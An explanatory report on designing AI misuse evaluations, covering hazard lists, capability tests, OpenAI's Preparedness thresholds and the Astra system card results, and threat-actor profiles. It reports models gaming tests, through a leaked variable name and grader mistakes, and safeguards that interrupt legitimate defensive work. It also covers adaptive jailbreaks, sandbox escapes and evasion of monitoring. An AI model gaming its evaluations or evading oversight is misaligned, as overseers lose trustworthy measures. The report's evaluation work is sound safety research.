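*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends this design to 1,235 prompts and varies both the language (English or Korean) and the setting (American or Korean). This lets an evaluator tell whether a model's refusals weaken because a request is in Korean or because it concerns Korean places and institutions. SOSBench, by contrast, relies mainly on American and international rules, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that other countries' standards may differ.

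### Why graders, filters and laws need definite entries

Graders will agree more easily on whether an answer explains how to make a listed substance than on whether it contributes to a catastrophe. Safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests or answers, also need clearly defined categories because they learn from labelled examples. Meta, for instance, trained Llama Guard 3 on MLCommons' hazard categories.

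If developers use the same list of hazards to train a classifier and to write its benchmark, any hazard missing from the list will be missing from both. The classifier won't learn to block that hazard and the benchmark won't test for it, so a perfect score is no evidence that the filter has no gaps. An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing a filter with a list that its builders didn't use.

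Definite entries also make results repeatable. A developer can run the same 12,000 prompts on each new version and see within hours whether its privacy protections have weakened. The grading models still make mistakes, and they flag many harmless answers because MLCommons designed them above all to avoid passing dangerous ones as safe. Grading the reference system with the same models offsets much of this bias, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

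Laws also depend on lists because people need to know in advance what they may not do. American laboratories, for example, must register with the government before they hold any microbe or toxin on the official list of "select agents". A supplier can check an order against such a list in seconds, which it could not do with a rule against selling "anything dangerous".

### What a refusal rate leaves out

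A model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless or wrong answer, so refusal rates and violation rates don't always add up to 100%. Jiang and colleagues found that most harmless answers on SOSBench came from safety training, but a few came from the model's lack of knowledge. A model that knew more might answer those questions correctly, which would raise its violation rate even if it were no more willing to help.

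Neither rate measures severity. AILuminate counts medical advice without a disclaimer as one violation, and it counts help with a chemical weapon the same way. Suppose two chatbots each break the rules in 120 of 12,000 answers, one only by leaving out disclaimers and the other only by helping with weapons. Both have an overall score of 1%. Their category scores differ, since the second chatbot failed on 12% of the weapons prompts, but those scores don't show whether its answers were vague or nearly complete. Ghosh and colleagues state that their categories were not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm, and Jiang and colleagues list severity scoring as future work.

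The rates also don't measure uplift. AILuminate takes a rough step in that direction by allowing general knowledge that any search engine would give. But it treats all users alike, even though the same obscure fact may be useless to a novice and already familiar to a professional. CSIS wants evaluations of dangerous capabilities to report the change in an attacker's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or need for expertise, none of which refusal counts measure.

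A model with a low violation rate is also less protected than the rate suggests, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers who learn from each reply can do better. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval raised its success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps by adapting its prompts to the model's answers. The main AILuminate test uses single questions with single answers and includes no such attackers. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals.

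Results from human users suggest the same caution. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. A benchmark that counted refusals of blunt requests would not have predicted this. However, the figure is self-reported, and participants did the tasks on a computer, not in a laboratory.

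Part of the explanation may be that many useful questions match no prohibited entry. Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre at NIST built a benchmark of such questions, called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that its 600 items are realistic chemistry problems that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The roughly 30 models tested usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A list of banned topics can't settle how the models should have responded, because the topic is the same whether the purpose is good or bad.

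Threats that combine entries are even harder to test. Ghosh and colleagues count a bad answer under the category of the prompt that produced it, even if the answer belongs in another category or in several. They describe such combinations as a problem the benchmark has yet to solve. Twelve categories form 66 pairs, so testing every pair would take 66,000 prompts at 1,000 per pair, and three-way combinations would take another 220,000.

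### Named chemicals and a rule about purpose

Arms control used lists long before AI developers did, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows one way to cover what a list misses. The treaty has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families, and governments must declare certain activities involving them and admit inspectors. But the ban itself is wider than the schedules. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

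Water companies and factories use chlorine in huge amounts, and it is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, could still treat chlorine attacks in Syria as chemical weapons use.

The Novichok nerve agents show how long a known hazard can stay off a list. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and one of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public in the early 1990s. The schedules still didn't name the agents in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The attack was illegal under the general purpose criterion, but the inspection rules for scheduled chemicals had never applied to these agents.

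Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of the agents, and Russia made a proposal of its own. The treaty's members adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes, the first additions ever made to the schedules, took effect in June 2020. The next known case came within three months, when somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones in structure but was not itself on the schedules.

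An AI evaluator can copy the treaty's design by adding an open category, such as "help with poisoning people by any means", to the named ones. Prompts for this category would describe the purpose without naming a substance. AILuminate's definitions are already open in this way, because they name chemical weapons only as examples. The prompts are the weak point, since contractors will mostly write about substances they have heard of. A rule about purpose also gives graders and filters more to judge. A customs officer can see a quantity and ask for a licence, whereas a chatbot often has only the user's word.

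### Ranking biological agents one at a time

In its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to turn a list of 28 biological agents into an estimate of risk. For each agent, analysts drew a tree of events, from the terrorists' choice of agent to the consequences of an attack, and gave every branch a probability. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and found fundamental faults.

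The most important criticism for AI evaluators is that the department treated attackers' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities, when terrorists observe a country's defences and change their plans. Suppose attackers could use option A, B or C, with a 30%, 25% or 20% chance of success, and analysts expect them to choose A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%. The overall chance of success is about 27%. If a new defence cuts A's chance to 5% and the analysts keep the same choice probabilities, the overall chance falls to about 12%. But attackers who always choose the best option would switch from A to B, and their chance of success would fall only from 30% to 25%.

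A developer that blocks every request about one hazard may greatly raise its average refusal rate while barely slowing an attacker who is willing to switch to another hazard. The score for the weakest category, weighted by severity, is a better guide to what such an attacker could do.

The council also objected to the department reporting each agent's risk as a share of the total. Shares show which agent is worst but not how large the total is. AILuminate's grades have a similar limitation because they compare a chatbot with a reference system. A "Very Good" means the chatbot violates the rules no more than half as often as the reference, which could still be too often for dangerous subjects. But MLCommons calculates the grades from absolute percentages, which readers can check where it publishes them.

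Other critics wanted to change the entries on the lists. Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018), at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, interviewed more than 120 experts for *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*. They argued that existing lists reflected past outbreaks and old weapons programmes, and that preparation should start from the traits that would let any microbe cause a global disaster. A trait-based approach can cover microbes that nobody has discovered or made yet.

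The World Health Organization's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) shifts the focus from single pathogens to families. More than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens, mostly viruses, in 28 viral families and one group of bacteria. The WHO compares research on familiar pathogens to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. It wants researchers to study representative members of each family, so that what they learn will help against an unknown relative.

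Both documents are mainly about preparing for outbreaks, not testing AI, and both still name specific pathogens. The WHO had to pick representative pathogens because laboratories need a specific one to work on when they develop a vaccine. AI evaluators also need specific examples when they write prompts. A reasonable compromise is to define the category by family or trait, then write prompts about several members, including some that the developer's safety training didn't cover. If the model refuses requests about the members covered in training but answers those about the others, it has learned to refuse particular names rather than the whole category.

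### Molecules and proteins that no list names

AI design tools can produce new candidate hazards faster than officials can add them to a list. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with software that normally searches for medicines. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, but many were new and therefore not on any list of names.

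Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, and a predicted poison may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce. Their test therefore doesn't show that anybody could have built a new weapon, but it does show that checking a design tool's output against a list of known substances would miss most of the potentially dangerous molecules. Their tool had no filter, and they suggested that developers offer such models through an online service where they can control who gets access.

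Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this software by using AI to redesign known proteins of concern, changing their sequences in ways that might preserve their function. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The software reliably caught the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

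The researchers told the software's developers about the weakness before publishing and worked with them on updates. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. The remaining 3% still matter because a customer can place more than one order.

The repair was also tested only on redesigned versions of known proteins, so the improved software had something to compare them with. For a harmful protein with no known relative, it would have much less to use for comparison, and the 97% doesn't reflect that limit. Evaluators of chatbots can make the same distinction by reporting separate results for listed hazards, altered versions of them and hazards outside the list. SOSBench's alternative names are a mild form of alteration, because they change only what the substance is called.

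### What a published list gives away

A list of hazards can give attackers ideas. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (Cullison, 2004) describes a 1999 memo from a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used in Kabul. Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in the memo that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept warning how easy these were to make. A benchmark with precise prompts could have a similar effect, particularly if it ranks hazards by severity or includes model answers. If its entries match those in a developer's filter, an attacker can also infer what the filter doesn't cover.

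The danger of publishing a hazard list depends on how much it adds to what is already public. SOSBench's prompts are available to anyone, but its starting terms come from published regulations, so naming them reveals little. The prompts combine those terms with scenarios in new ways, though correct answers would be more dangerous than the prompts themselves. Wittmann and colleagues were more cautious, withholding their redesigned sequences from general publication and arranging for an independent biosecurity organisation to decide which researchers may see them.

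Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the test questions. MLCommons describes its practice prompts as public on its website, though Ghosh and colleagues specify that anyone can download a tenth of them and that MLCommons provides the rest on request. It keeps its official prompts and the details of its graders confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the official prompts on, say, chemical weapons are realistic. An evaluator can partly address this by publishing the definitions, the grading rules, the number of prompts per entry and some harmless examples, and by letting a few independent specialists inspect the rest.

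For the most sensitive entries, even the developer may not know what to test. NIST notes that information about some chemical and biological risks is closely guarded, and suggests that government agencies study them in classified settings. An agency could run its own secret prompts and give the developer only the scores. The developer would learn that its safeguards had failed on a chemistry prompt, but it might have to fix them without knowing which one.

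## Starting from a list of capabilities: what the model can do

A hazard list fails when an attacker chooses something that isn't on it. The skills an attacker needs change more slowly than the hazards do. Anyone who attacks a hospital's network has to find a way in and avoid detection long enough to do damage, whichever malicious software they use.

An evaluator who starts from capabilities breaks a harmful activity into tasks, finds the bottlenecks and builds a safe proxy task for each. The last step is to set the capability threshold at which the developer adds safeguards.

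Suppose a gang needs 100 hours for the hospital attack: 10 to collect information, 60 to find a usable software flaw and 30 for everything afterwards. A model that collects all the information instantly saves the gang only 10 hours, while one that cuts the search for a flaw by three-quarters saves 45. The search then takes 15 hours, so the 30 hours of later work become the bottleneck. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the analysis as models improve, or they will keep testing a skill that no longer limits attackers.

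### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of major incidents, to choose seven typical attacks. These included phishing, malware and denial of service, which overloads a website until it stops working. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and involved work that AI might take over.

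The team divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance (learning about the target) to the attacker's final aim, such as stealing files. They then looked for the stages that required the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of how the stages compared in historical cases. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context.

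Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and an evaluator could track what a basket of typical attacks costs the attacker as AI improves. The cost could fall because the model saves time, succeeds more often, reduces the expertise required or repeats the task against many targets.

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a security company. The model had 30 turns at each and solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting software flaws.

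The model is now far out of date, but the differences between its skills are still instructive. Cyber evaluations at the time focused mostly on exploiting flaws, which was Gemini's weakest area. An evaluator who tested only that would have missed that Gemini was relatively good at staying hidden. The team suggests that the challenges that tested staying hidden may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands.

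The method is less convincing on cost. The team planned to give each model a "cost differential score", but mainly reports success rates, with a chart of possible savings by stage. A model that solves 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection doesn't necessarily save attackers 40% of the time they spend on it. The choice of attacks also depends on what Google could observe, including how known hacking groups used Gemini. A new kind of attack, or one planned entirely on another company's model, might not appear in those records.

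### Lists of worrying biological capabilities

Biological attacks are rare, so evaluators can't build a similar basket from thousands of cases. They can start instead from research that scientists already consider risky. Pannu, Inglesby and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, point out that biologists have worked for decades to reduce the risk of research leading to major outbreaks, through accident or misuse. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to prioritize the capabilities with the worst possible consequences.

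*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) applies earlier studies of dual-use research to AI models trained on biological data. An evaluator can do the same by choosing a type of experiment that scientists treat with special caution and listing the model abilities that would make it easier. Like a list of pathogen traits, this list doesn't depend on a particular microbe.

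Unlike a chatbot, one of these biological tools might take a protein's sequence and predict the effect of changing it, without ever receiving a request in ordinary language that it could refuse. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that tools that speed up vaccine research could also help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures.

Zakaria was presenting an index published in 2025 by RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. Its compilers found over 1,000 AI-enabled biological tools, of which several dozen were both state of the art and relevant to steps in developing a biological weapon. Several dozen tools are few enough to test thoroughly, which would be impossible for all 1,000. Such an index needs regular updates because new tools keep appearing, and RAND has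 a follow-up project, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

Evaluators have to find out whether a tool's output works. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2025) propose a capability-based framework for systems that combine AI with biology, and they treat evaluating biological outputs as a separate problem. A grader can check a chatbot's explanation against a textbook, but only a laboratory experiment can confirm that a newly designed protein works. If the design is dangerous, evaluators should not make the protein just to grade a test.

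### What OpenAI's thresholds require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each main category. Under the framework, a High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The operative wording for the two misuse categories is as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat | enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
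| Cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a general goal |
| Safeguards | before release | during development as well |

The biological wording mostly describes what a person could do with the model's help, while the cyber wording describes what the model could do, largely by itself. The word "counterfactual" also requires a comparison, and at the High level the baseline is the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed as the technology improves, so help that any free chatbot gives in 2026 can still count towards the High level.

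Other developers use different names and starting points. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes. Two developers could therefore get the same score on the same test and reach different decisions.

Words such as "meaningful", "many" and "hardened" also leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that the framework doesn't give the details of the capability tests. OpenAI describes those in the system card, a report published with each major model, so readers need both documents to see how OpenAI turned a test score into a level.

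### Biological tests for GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how OpenAI turns these levels into tests. For the High level, the company assumes that a novice's main bottleneck is practical laboratory skill, particularly troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people get from doing experiments themselves. It used four sets of questions:

| Questions about | Number | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
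|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The threshold for tacit knowledge is the score the experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

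Astra's result for tacit knowledge depends on how refusals are scored. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, so it passes the threshold if refusals count as correct but not if they count as wrong. It also passes if refusals are excluded, because it got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86%. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on assuming that Astra knew every answer it withheld, though it may have refused the harder questions.

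SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, excludes refusals from its calculation. It reports 57.8% on its virology test for a pre-release version, compared with OpenAI's adjusted 63.1%. Both scores are well above the threshold, but for a model close to it, how evaluators treat refusals could determine whether the developer adds safeguards.

The Critical level concerns new threats, so a test with published answers would be of limited use. OpenAI mainly used results that its collaborators had already obtained in the laboratory but not published. The model had to predict them:

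| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which virus proteins can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations arise as a virus and its bacterial host evolve | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The tests use different scales, and lower is better on the last one. Some of the scores come from versions that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. No version reached any of the thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards in biology. The company says most of these thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

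A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in two ways. It can help an expert create something new, or it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated threat without human intervention. All four tests concern biological design, which the expert would need, so failing them is better evidence against the first way than the second. The regulated threat could already exist, so weak design skills don't rule out a model producing it. OpenAI may have other reasons for ruling that out, but these four results aren't enough.

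OpenAI also retired two older tests because a model could score higher on them without being more capable. In one, the model had to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some versions of the model learned from a variable name in the test environment that there was only one. In the other, a second AI model graded the DNA sequences that the tested model designed, so a higher score could have meant that the tested model had learned the grader's mistakes.

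### The cyber results of 2026

Cyber scores rose so quickly that individual tests soon stopped being useful. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. By September 2026 it had retired the test because models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

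The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In 2026, completed runs rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 within weeks. Chance could explain part of the rise. If the true success rate had been 45% throughout, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

Finishing such a long attack at all is more significant. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, a model would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time. A completion rate of 30% implies about 96% per step, and 60% implies about 98%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often retry, but the arithmetic shows how a small improvement in reliability, which a test of single steps might barely detect, can double the number of completed attacks.

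Harder tests led OpenAI to place a model at the Critical level for the first time. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

The system card compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the tests come from Irregular, an outside security company:

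| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Escaping from software like that used inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Analysing programs without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

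The strongest evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and told it to break into them. The experts supervised but could not give the model ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they had the model adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

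Whether this meets the threshold depends on how one reads it. OpenAI has shown that Astra can break into at least two hardened systems, but it doesn't say how many count as "many". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's decision is still reasonable, because tests give a lower bound on what a model can do and an attacker might have more time or better tools. But another company could have stayed at High on the same evidence.

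The wording is also loose about what should happen once a model is Critical. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let some other work continue. On August 18, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that many Astra workloads were still on hold. Letting some work continue is consistent with the framework if the new requirements were adequate, but OpenAI itself judges whether they were.

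OpenAI estimated that the added monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating on November 5, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These results show how productive people can be with the model, but they aren't direct evidence that it meets a threshold based on what it can do without them. The findings also help defenders, since Mozilla has started releasing fixes.

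### How saturated tests lead to "cannot rule out"

Once a model passes all the capability tests, the evaluator no longer has evidence that it is below the threshold. But many of the tests are easier than the real task, so passing them doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold either. Developers then say that they "cannot rule out" the capability.

Anthropic has dealt with this by setting two bounds. A score below the "rule-out" bound indicates that a model doesn't need the next level of safeguards, and one above the "rule-in" bound indicates that it does. If the bounds were 50% and 90%, a score of 70% would indicate neither. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post about such thresholds, describes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as ambiguous in this way. The company's models exceeded some of the rule-out bounds for the highest level it tested, partly because they had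 remembered answers instead of working them out. Anthropic still appeared confident that they didn't need that level of safeguards.

On SecureBio's virology questions, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, o1 better than 89% and o3 better than 95%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. OpenAI's threshold is at about the 80th percentile, so o1 had already passed it. Every later model that passes gets the same result, whether it is slightly better than o1 or could guide a novice through an entire project.

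In cybersecurity, the uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days because OpenAI could test the model on a real browser and operating system. In biology, uncertainty has lasted much longer. OpenAI first rated a product High in July 2025, and more than a year later it was still treating Astra as High only as a precaution. It now thinks two of its four tests for that level may be saturated, and says further uplift trials in the laboratory could still change the conclusion.

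Treating such a model as dangerous is sensible if the possible harm is severe, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. A model barely above the threshold also gets the same rating as one far above it. Evaluators can limit the problem by preparing a harder test before models saturate the current one. They should also state in advance which result would lower the rating, because otherwise "cannot rule out" may become permanent, whatever the model can do.

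### Skills that nobody lists

A major practical advantage of capability tests is that a developer can run them before anyone is harmed. OpenAI could still delay Astra's release when it learned that the model could break into a browser. The result is also relevant to hospitals, banks and power companies, since they all use browsers.

This approach misses any skill the evaluator doesn't think of. All six automated cyber tests in Astra's system card involve software, such as finding flaws or analysing programs, and none involves persuading a person to help. A gang could get into the hospital by convincing a receptionist to reveal a password, and a model that excelled at this might score no higher on any of the six. Rodriguez and colleagues included phishing in their basket and criticised evaluators for neglecting reconnaissance and evasion. A year later, most of OpenAI's automated tests were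 again about exploiting software.

Irregular's tests partly fill the gap. Astra's success rate on the short challenges was 100% in exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in avoiding detection. In 2025, Gemini did best at avoiding detection and worst at exploiting flaws. The two sets of challenges differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, an evaluator who had dropped exploitation from the list in 2025 because Gemini was bad at it would have missed the largest change.

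### Skills that matter only together

Scoring abilities separately can also miss what they make possible together. Suppose one AI system can design proteins but only an expert can operate it, while a chatbot designs proteins badly but is good at operating scientific software. Each might pass a safety review on its own. A novice with access to both could have the chatbot operate the design system and get designs that neither the novice nor the chatbot could have produced alone.

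Experts consulted for the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) described two risks of this kind. General models could reduce the expertise people need to use advanced biological tools, by teaching users, solving problems, choosing tools or running them. They could also help skilled people develop more advanced threats.

Evaluators can test for this by giving the model the tools. In OpenAI's test on the evolution of viruses and bacteria, Astra had access to several specialised biological models and still missed the threshold. But an evaluator can't try every tool, and a model may be able to build one that it lacks. When SecureBio asked Astra to recreate biological AI models from published papers, its versions reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models keep improving at this, restricting access to a risky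 tool will offer less protection when its description is public.

OpenAI's framework recognises one such combination. A model with High cyber skills that could also act for long periods without direction might get around the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to limit every other risk. OpenAI would have to consider its tests for the two abilities together, even though the framework places them in different categories.

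### Physical steps outside the model

Proxy tasks are much closer to the real activity in computer security than in biology. When Astra broke into the official version of a browser, it did what an attacker would do, on the same software. OpenAI's biological questions test whether a model can find an error in a laboratory procedure. They don't show whether a novice would make the correction properly, notice the next error or have the materials to continue.

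The same score should therefore be weighed differently in the two fields. If a model exploits 80% of the flaws in current software, an attacker with access to that software could probably exploit many of them too. If a model correctly answers 80% of questions about laboratory problems, it could raise a novice's chance of success a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether lack of knowledge was what held the novice back.

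The difference is smaller for the hospital attack as a whole, because the harm also depends on how quickly staff disconnect the network and restore records from backup.

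## Starting from the threat actor: who is helped, and how far

Whether lack of knowledge is what holds somebody back depends on who that person is. An evaluator who starts from the threat actor therefore chooses a person or group before choosing a test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Describe the actor's skills, money, equipment, helpers and time.
2. Measure what people who fit that description achieve without the model.
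3. Measure what similar people achieve with it. The difference is the uplift.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about laboratory problems. A novice who could answer 5% with a search engine gains up to 75 percentage points by copying the model's answers. A state laboratory whose staff already answer 90% gains nothing, and the staff would do worse if they deferred to the model.

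Other capabilities help the laboratory more than the novice. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A laboratory that can make 300 designs can expect several successes. Somebody who can make only one has about a 5% chance of success, and most novices couldn't make even one.

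### How developers describe attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker from twelve developers' published safety policies as of April 2026. It covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The paper is part of a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University, but Zhang quotes the policies word for word, so readers can check the survey against the originals.

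Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most precise description of an attacker. Its attacker has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking into critical infrastructure. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, but it doesn't describe an attacker for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without quantifying their resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for either risk.

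Vague descriptions of threat actors make results hard to compare. One developer might test people who have never studied biology and another might test second-year biology students, and both could report "no significant uplift for low-skilled actors". Several developers also promise to test their models the way a real attacker would use them. Zhang points out that nobody can check that promise unless the developer says which attacker it means.

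Zhang also notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models mostly haven't published such descriptions. These developers need them most, because they can't withdraw a model or monitor its users once anyone can download it.

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang proposes six attributes to replace labels such as "well-resourced". Five have five tiers each, and the sixth, infrastructure, has four.

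| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it settles in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | writes prompts for an ordinary chatbot | makes breakthroughs in AI | how hard the evaluators work to get the best out of the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | knows nothing relevant | has mastered the field | who takes part, and which steps they get for free |
| Organizational capacity | one person or a tiny cluster | an institution of 100 or more | how many people work together, and over how many sessions |
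| Operational infrastructure | things anyone can get | large purpose-built facilities | the software and equipment provided |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | over $10 million | the budget for computing and purchases |
| Time horizon | under 24 hours | over six months | the length of the test, including time to learn the tools |

Zhang based the money tiers on past attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its chemical weapons programme. The time tiers have a weaker basis because they combine data on two different phases of an attack: how long terrorists planned their attacks and how long hackers stayed in a network before anyone noticed.

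RAND had already described five levels of attacker in a report on protecting model weights from theft. In Zhang's summary, the first three are amateurs, lone professionals, and crime syndicates and insiders. The last two cover the world's most capable cyber institutions, first in their standard operations and then in their top priorities. Each level sets skills, money and time together. The lone professional, for example, has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. This makes the levels easy to cite, but they don't fit a rich amateur or an expert with no money, both of whom Zhang's separate attributes can describe.

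Security companies and governments also use STIX, a standard vocabulary for sharing information about attackers. It has twelve types of actor, such as "criminal" and "terrorist", seven roles and seven levels of sophistication. Zhang borrowed from its sophistication scale but considers STIX better suited to labelling intelligence reports than to setting up tests.

### How a profile determines the number of attempts

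Evaluators often report the chance that a model solves a task at least once in several attempts, written as pass@5 for five attempts and pass@100 for a hundred. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, pass@5 is about 14% and pass@100 is about 95%. The same model could look weak or dangerous depending on the number of attempts, which the evaluator may have chosen for convenience.

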